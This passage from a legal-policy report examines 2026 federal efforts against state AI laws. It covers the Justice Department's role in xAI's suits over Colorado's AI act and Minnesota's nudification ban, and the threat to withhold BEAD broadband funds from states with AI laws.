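- violated the dormant Commerce Clause by covering any system that affects even one Colorado resident, which might require retraining models nationwide;
- was too vague, because it did not adequately define terms such as "reasonable care"; and
- violated the Equal Protection Clause by exempting AI systems used to increase diversity.

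On 24 April, the Justice Department asked to join xAI's challenge to Colorado's AI law, and the court agreed. The law firm Proskauer thought this was the government's first attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted that the Commerce list was six weeks overdue, but that the order had already singled out Colorado's law.

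The department made only the equal-protection argument. It alleged that Colorado's law effectively compelled discrimination by making companies liable on the basis of "statistics alone". By this reasoning, a company whose hiring software selected fewer women would have to adjust it with sex in mind, and some men would lose out because the number of jobs is limited. The department also alleged that the exemption for systems that "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination" authorized discrimination. Harmeet Dhillon, the head of its Civil Rights Division, said in *Justice Department Intervenes in xAI lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) that laws requiring companies "to infect their products with woke DEI ideology are illegal".

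The claim about compelled discrimination has some support in Supreme Court decisions. In *Texas Department of Housing v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), the Court allowed housing lawsuits over policies with unequal effects, but warned that liability based only on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions. Colorado would answer that its law covered only "unlawful" differences and required reasonable care, so a disparity alone would not make a company liable. To win on this claim, the department would need a judge to reject that reading.

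The department could support its objection to the exemption with *Reitman v. Mulkey* (1967), in which the Court struck down a California constitutional amendment that protected property owners' right to discriminate. Colorado could reply that its exemption merely left some conduct outside one state law, and that federal civil rights law still applied to that conduct. Even if the department won, a judge might strike only the exemption, which would leave companies with more duties under the Colorado law than before.

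The department's choice to argue equal protection is weak evidence of what it thinks of the dormant Commerce Clause. The Civil Rights Act gave it a right to join only because the case included an equal-protection claim, and xAI was already making the Commerce Clause argument. An equal-protection victory over Colorado would threaten other states' laws on algorithmic bias, but it would be of little use against SB 53 or the RAISE Act, which don't regulate differences between groups. The department has not yet brought its own case against a state AI law on either ground named in the order.

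After the department joined, xAI agreed to wait to request a preliminary injunction until Weiser had finished writing rules under the law, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*. Weiser agreed not to enforce the law against xAI until the court decided that request, but the agreement did not protect other companies from enforcement.

Colorado's legislature then replaced the law in May with the narrower one based on notices to consumers. No court appears to have ruled on whether the original was constitutional, and its repeal before the June start date left little for a judge to block. A challenge to the replacement would need new arguments, because the new law drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, which was the main target of the department's complaint.

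The administration got much of what it wanted in Colorado, but how much the lawsuit contributed is unclear. Legislators had already postponed the law once and were trying to amend it when xAI sued. The federal complaint may have strengthened the case for replacing the law, but it did not create a precedent that the department could use against another state.

### The Minnesota case

Minnesota's law prohibits anyone who controls a website, app or other software from letting users "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person. This means altering or generating an image to show an intimate body part not shown in the original, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it was real. The penalty can reach $500,000, and victims can sue. Three women testified at a legislative hearing that a man they trusted had made such images of them, and one said he had done the same to more than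 80 other women. Only one of the 198 legislators who voted opposed the bill, and the governor signed it on 7 May 2026.

xAI sued on 27 July, five days before the law took effect, arguing that it violates the First Amendment. Two days later it asked for an emergency order. Judge Donovan Frank refused on 31 July. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), he wrote that waiting nearly three months after the law was signed "suggests that harm is not immediate".

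The Justice Department filed a statement of interest on 18 August, the day before the hearing on a preliminary injunction. Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported that the department took no position on the injunction but argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law and warned that heavy state regulation could slow the AI industry. Neither point makes the law invalid. States may usually prohibit more than Congress does, and slowing an industry is a policy objection unless the burden violates the Constitution.

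The filing was also a test of Sacks's assurance about child safety, because Minnesota defended the ban partly as a way to combat child sexual abuse material. The department's support for xAI is consistent with Bullock's narrower reading of the order's child-safety exception.

Frank denied the preliminary injunction on 4 September. Courts deciding such a request consider whether the challenger is likely to win, whether it will suffer harm that money cannot repair, how that harm compares with the harm an injunction would cause, and the public interest. Frank found that xAI had not shown irreparable harm, partly because of its delay, and that the balance of harms "tips steeply in favor of the State". *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban* (Klasfeld, 2026) called the decision a defeat for the department too, but Frank left the First Amendment question for later. On 9 September, he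 also refused to block the law during xAI's appeal (Miller, 2026, *xAI loses bid to freeze Minnesota AI ‘nudify’ law during appeal*).

The Eighth Circuit reversed that last outcome on 2 October by granting xAI an injunction for the duration of the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS Minnesota, reported that the order was a single sentence without reasons. News outlets described the law as on hold, but the emergency motion in July asked the court only to bar enforcement against xAI, so the order may not protect other companies. The Eighth Circuit apparently had not decided the appeal itself by early December.

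The appeals judges gave no reasons, so they may have thought the ban was probably unconstitutional, or they may only have disagreed with Frank about harm and delay. In February the same court refused to block Minnesota's law on political deepfakes because a state legislator had waited 16 months to ask, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). xAI had waited less than three months and sued before the ban took effect, which may explain the different outcome. There is no evidence that the Justice Department's filing influenced the judges.

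The ban's validity is unsettled. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) argues that xAI is attacking the whole law while effectively conceding that many of its applications are constitutional, and that any free-speech rights at stake belong to xAI's users. xAI's best argument is that a platform can owe penalties whenever a user manages to create a prohibited image, whatever the platform knew or intended. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a similar rule for booksellers who stocked obscene books, because it would make them afraid to sell lawful ones. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota and the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression also thought that some of the law's language went too far.

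xAI's own statement to the court weakens the dormant Commerce Clause argument. The company said it would suspend features for Minnesota users to avoid fines, MPR News (2026) reported. If a company can switch off an image tool in one state, that state's rule need not become a national one. This reasoning doesn't extend to rules about how a company trains or tests a model, because the company can't vary those practices by state so easily.

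In a separate case in March 2026, a federal judge in California did consider the strength of xAI's legal arguments and refused to block a state law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge criticizing the company's "generalizations and hypotheticals". The ruling was preliminary, but it suggests challengers will need detailed evidence of how a transparency law harms them.

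### The department's own suits

By early December 2026, the Justice Department did not appear to have brought its own lawsuit against a state AI law. It had joined xAI's case in Colorado and filed a statement in Minnesota, but neither had led to a ruling that a state AI law was invalid.

The department has been much quicker to sue states over other subjects. Law360's *DOJ Sues DC, 3 More States Over Immigrant In-State Tuition* counts more than two dozen state laws that the administration has challenged over tuition for unauthorized immigrants. The department also sued Minnesota in 2026 over a ban on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. In both areas, the department can cite a federal statute, but Congress has passed no comparable law for AI developers. That probably explains much of the department's caution about challenging state AI laws, though the missing Commerce list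 may have contributed.

In November the department announced a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, named after the term for AI that Trump had told agencies to adopt in September. The new group will lead prosecutions of people, companies and foreign states that misuse AI. *US Justice Department sets up AI task force* (Stanciuc, 2026), citing Nextgov, reports that it will also absorb the AI Litigation Task Force, according to an internal memo of 13 October from Attorney General Todd Blanche. The original unit could keep its "sole responsibility" for challenging state AI laws inside the new group, but its leaders now also have criminal cases to handle.

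On 3 December the Department of Justice (2026) announced the new task force's guidance on how prosecutors will judge compliance programs at companies that develop or use AI. The guidance concerns violations of federal law and does not excuse a company from any state AI law.

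## Whether states can lose broadband and other federal money over their AI laws

Bullock thought section 5 was the part of the order most likely to affect state AI legislation, because a state might give up a valid law to keep its federal grants.

### How Congress divided the broadband money

Congress assigned BEAD to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency in the Commerce Department. The program serves 56 states and territories, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) Program* (2025).

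The statute, *Grants for broadband deployment* in the U.S. Code, sets a formula for dividing the $42.45 billion. It reserves 10% for areas where building networks is unusually expensive and gives each state at least $100 million. NTIA must divide the rest according to each state's share of the country's "unserved" locations, regardless of the state's laws on other subjects. Unserved locations lack reliable service of at least 25 megabits per second for downloads and 3 for uploads.

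NTIA announced the allotments in June 2023. In June 2025 it restructured the program to favor the cheapest ways of connecting people and withdrew its approval for spending on anything except networks. By March 2026 the agency had approved 50 of the 56 spending plans. S&P Global's *Companies face compliance limbo as Trump administration targets state AI laws* (2026) put the cost of building networks at roughly $21 billion, leaving about $21 billion in non-deployment funds.

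The statute lets states spend BEAD money on more than building networks. For example, they may map broadband coverage, install Wi-Fi in apartment buildings and help people buy devices. Section 5(a) of the order threatens only the funds for such non-deployment uses, so a state on the Commerce list would keep its grant for building networks.

### What California could lose

NTIA allotted California about $1.86 billion in 2023. *Trump Administration Could Nullify California Internet Protections* (Dayen, 2026) reports that the state's grant for building networks came to $1.42 billion. California could lose roughly the difference, about $440 million, if Commerce listed SB 53 or another of the state's AI laws.

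California's annual budget exceeds $300 billion, so the loss would be less than 0.2% of one year's spending. The state would have to weigh that one-time loss against giving up rules for some of the world's largest AI developers, many of which are headquartered there.

Other states have more to lose. According to S&P Global, state lawmakers estimated that Texas and North Carolina would each have over $1 billion in non-deployment funds. Bullock quotes the commentators Daniel Cochrane and Jack Fitzhenry, who argued in 2025 that smaller conservative states with many rural residents need BEAD money, while California and New York "can afford to take a pass". The threat may therefore work best on states whose leaders already support Trump. Those leaders also have political reasons to avoid a fight with the White House.

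### The government's case

The BEAD statute gives NTIA considerable discretion. Before approving a state's plan, the agency must find that the proposed spending is "in the public interest" and serves the purposes of the act. States may also spend money on "any use determined necessary" by the head of NTIA "to facilitate the goals of the Program". The government could argue that this discretion lets NTIA favor states whose laws will not hinder the services that run on new networks.

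The order requires Commerce to explain in its notice how differing state AI laws threaten "BEAD-funded deployments" and "the growth of AI applications reliant on high-speed networks", according to ISE Magazine's *New Executive Order Ties State AI Laws to BEAD Non-Deployment Funding*. NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, told a House subcommittee in June 2026 that broadband and AI have a "symbiotic relationship".

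This argument stretches the text, because the provisions on public interest and necessary uses concern how a state spends its grant. They let NTIA reject a wasteful project or add a new kind of spending, such as upgrades to 911 systems. They do not mention refusing money for a permitted use because of an unrelated state law. Bullock also found it hard to imagine how transparency rules for AI companies could significantly affect anyone's ability to build a broadband network.

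The government's procedural defenses are stronger. States usually challenge federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside decisions that are unlawful or "arbitrary and capricious". But 47 U.S.C. 1702(o) exempts NTIA's BEAD decisions from that act. In lawsuits under the BEAD statute, section 1702(n) requires courts to uphold those decisions unless they result from corruption, fraud or misconduct, so a judge who concluded that NTIA had misread the statute might still have to rule for the agency.

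States might avoid that standard by arguing that NTIA had exceeded its powers. Bullock notes that courts sometimes treat such a claim as outside the statute, and so not subject to its standard of review, but that this exception is narrow. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court compared this type of claim to a "Hail Mary pass". A constitutional claim is more likely to get a full hearing, because the Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be clear if it intends to bar courts from hearing such claims.

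The exemption may not cover the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress before they take effect. On 16 December 2025 Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office, decided that NTIA's restructuring notice was a rule and that NTIA should have submitted it. The Congressional Record (2025) reprints the decision, and Cooley's *GAO Opinion Complicates NTIA’s BEAD ‘Benefit of the Bargain’ Rule* (2025) explains it. A notice denying money over AI laws would probably have to be submitted too. This would be only a small obstacle, since NTIA can easily submit a notice and most courts have refused to hear lawsuits over an agency's failure to do so.

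### The states' case

States would first point to the statute's funding formula, which has no condition about AI. Under the statute, NTIA "shall make available" the rest of a state's allotment once it approves the state's final plan. NTIA could reply that the plans it approved covered only networks. The statute also lists reasons for taking back money a state has already received, including poor performance and wasteful or fraudulent spending. Having an AI law is not one of them, but the list preserves any other authority NTIA has.

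The failed 2025 moratorium also supports the states, because its supporters had little reason to amend the BEAD statute if NTIA could already impose an AI condition. *Impacts of Section 0012 AI Moratorium Provisions on BEAD Funding*, by Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat who opposed the proposal, explained that the Senate's amendment would have let NTIA take back money already committed to states and attach an AI condition when it awarded the money again. The proposal's Republican sponsor, Ted Cruz, disputed how much money it would affect.

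States would also rely on the Spending Clause, which lets Congress attach conditions to federal money. In *Pennhurst State School v. Halderman* (1981), the Supreme Court held that Congress must state such conditions clearly, so that states know what they are accepting. When states joined BEAD, neither the statute nor their allotments mentioned AI. The government could answer that a state would see the new condition before signing an agreement for its non-deployment funds. That answer is less persuasive because Congress did not write the condition, and the *Pennhurst* test is whether the statute's terms are clear.

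A condition must also relate to the purpose of the money. *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987) upheld a law withholding 5% of certain highway funds from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol. The Court reasoned that the drinking age affected highway safety. The link between an AI company's safety protocols and rural internet access is much weaker.

Finally, Congress may not use money to coerce states. In *NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012), the Court ruled that Congress could not threaten to take away all of a state's Medicaid money for refusing to expand the program. That money made up over 10% of the average state's budget. Bullock thought the order's plan was arguably coercive, but California's $440 million is a far smaller share of its budget. States have better arguments about notice and relatedness.

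### The ruling on transport grants

A federal court in Rhode Island considered a similar tactic in 2025. After Trump ordered agencies to keep federal funds from "sanctuary" jurisdictions, the Transportation Department required its grant recipients to cooperate in enforcing immigration law. States sued and won a preliminary injunction. In early November the court ruled against the department on three grounds, according to Bullock:

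- The statutes that created the grants gave the department no authority to impose the conditions.
- The conditions were arbitrary and capricious under the Administrative Procedure Act.
- They violated the Spending Clause.

The decision does not bind judges elsewhere, and Bullock noted a month later that higher courts might still overturn it. Its reasoning also applies only partly to BEAD. NTIA's exemption prevents states from arguing that a decision was arbitrary and capricious, and they could argue that NTIA lacked authority only if a judge accepted the narrow exception to section 1702(n). The Spending Clause reasoning applies most easily, because AI laws have as little to do with broadband as immigration enforcement does with roads. Bullock gave states "at least a decent chance" of winning, which seems fair given how much the BEAD statute favors the agency in court.

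### California and net neutrality

NTIA has already used BEAD to restrict state laws on another subject. In November 2025 it added a term known as Condition 50 to its grant agreements, which stops states from enforcing net neutrality rules or regulating broadband prices. Net neutrality rules require internet providers to treat all websites and apps equally. Dayen reported that the restriction lasts 14 years for California and covers every provider that receives BEAD money, even outside the projects it funds.

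California accepted its $1.4 billion on 3 November 2026, the last state to do so. *California accepts big broadband money from Trump* (Johnson, 2026) cites a Public Knowledge estimate that the terms could cost Californians up to $16 billion through 2040. The state's utilities commission sent Commerce a letter calling the terms vague and saying they did not override state law. *NTIA Not Swayed by California Public Utility Letter on BEAD Conditions* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the administration gave that objection little weight.

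If California enforces its net neutrality law and NTIA tries to recover the grant, a court may have to decide how far NTIA's power to attach conditions to grants extends. A loss for NTIA would make an AI condition extremely hard to defend, but a win would not settle the question for AI laws, because net neutrality concerns the service that BEAD pays for. The dispute also shows that a wealthy state hostile to Trump may sign an agreement it considers unlawful when over $1 billion depends on it.

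### Other federal grants

Section 5(b) could affect much more money. The federal government gives state and local governments about $1 trillion a year in grants, and more than a quarter of that is discretionary, according to Bullock.

Whether an agency may add an AI condition depends on the statute behind each grant. If Congress lets an agency fund whichever state technology projects it finds most promising, the agency could plausibly prefer states with few AI rules, and the statute would give a court little basis to stop it. An agency has no similar choice when Congress creates a grant for repairing bridges and lists the criteria for awarding it. For this reason, Bullock expected most discretionary grants to be unaffected by the order.

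The special protections for BEAD decisions do not cover these other programs. States could usually bring all three claims that succeeded in Rhode Island, so an agency without clear discretion would have a weaker defense than NTIA.

As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have added an AI condition to its discretionary grants. In June, the Associated Press reported that the White House had not indicated that it had withheld money over a state AI law (ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026)).

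### The missing list and notice

In February, two Republican members of Congress, Gabe Evans of Colorado and Nick Langworthy of New York, urged Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to include Colorado's AI law and New York's RAISE Act on the Commerce list, which was due by 11 March along with the BEAD notice. Earlier in February, Lutnick had promised senators that the department would spend the non-deployment funds "according to the statute". When asked how the order fitted with that statute, he said he was not "sufficiently familiar to answer", S&P Global reported.

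Days before the deadline, NTIA said it needed more time to review comments on how states should use the money. It released neither its general spending guidance nor the notice about AI laws. In April Lutnick said he expected a plan "over the next two months". On 30 June Roth promised the guidance "this summer" but told the House subcommittee that NTIA had made "no final decision" on the AI notice, according to Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold* (2026). Doris Matsui, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, objected that Congress "did not condition broadband funding on whether a state regulates AI".

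On 3 September NTIA said it would spend some of the remaining money on another round of network building, for homes and businesses the earlier round missed. The next day it said that more guidance on non-deployment funds would not come right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). The new round may weaken the order's threat by leaving less non-deployment money to withhold.

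Later that month six senators, including the Republicans Susan Collins and Bill Cassidy, wrote to NTIA asking it to tell states which uses it would approve. Roll Call's *Senators press administration for answers on broadband funds* (2026) described a series of deadlines that the department had set and missed. By early December NTIA still did not appear to have issued its guidance or the AI notice.

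Commerce does not appear to have published its list of onerous laws. AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026* gives the publication date as 11 March and includes Colorado's act and SB 53 among the laws listed. But Axios and Jung both reported after that date that the list was still unpublished, so the wiki entry is probably wrong.

The delay has also weakened the threat. States cannot spend the $21 billion until NTIA issues guidance (Pope, 2026, *Federal delays are holding up $21 billion for rural internet projects*). This applies whether or not they regulate AI, so repealing an AI law now would not get a state its money any sooner.

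### The effect on state legislatures

Lawmakers introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, Justine Gluck of the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press in June. Republicans sponsored some of them. The tracking firm MultiState.ai counted 145 new AI laws in 2025, over 50% more than in 2024. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) reported that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 considered AI bills. CCIA, a technology trade association, wants a consistent national approach, which gives it a reason to emphasize the number of state proposals, but its account agrees with Gluck's.

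Some of these bills became demanding laws. California enacted several on chatbots and digital replicas of people. Illinois went further than California's SB 53 by requiring certain developers of advanced models to undergo independent audits. The Illinois bill passed almost unanimously, with Republican support. Its sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed Trump's threat, telling the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent".

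The figures rule out a general retreat, but the order may still have influenced what the bills contained. The Associated Press found that lawmakers had moved from broad proposals, such as holding developers responsible for biased systems, to more targeted ones. It attributed the change to governors who had vetoed or otherwise stopped earlier bills as too hard on the industry. Colorado's narrower replacement law fits this pattern.

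Bill counts are also weak evidence about the states that Bullock thought most likely to give in. Illinois and California are large states with Democratic governors, and neither depends heavily on BEAD. The counts don't include bills that legislators in small rural states may have decided not to introduce because of the order.
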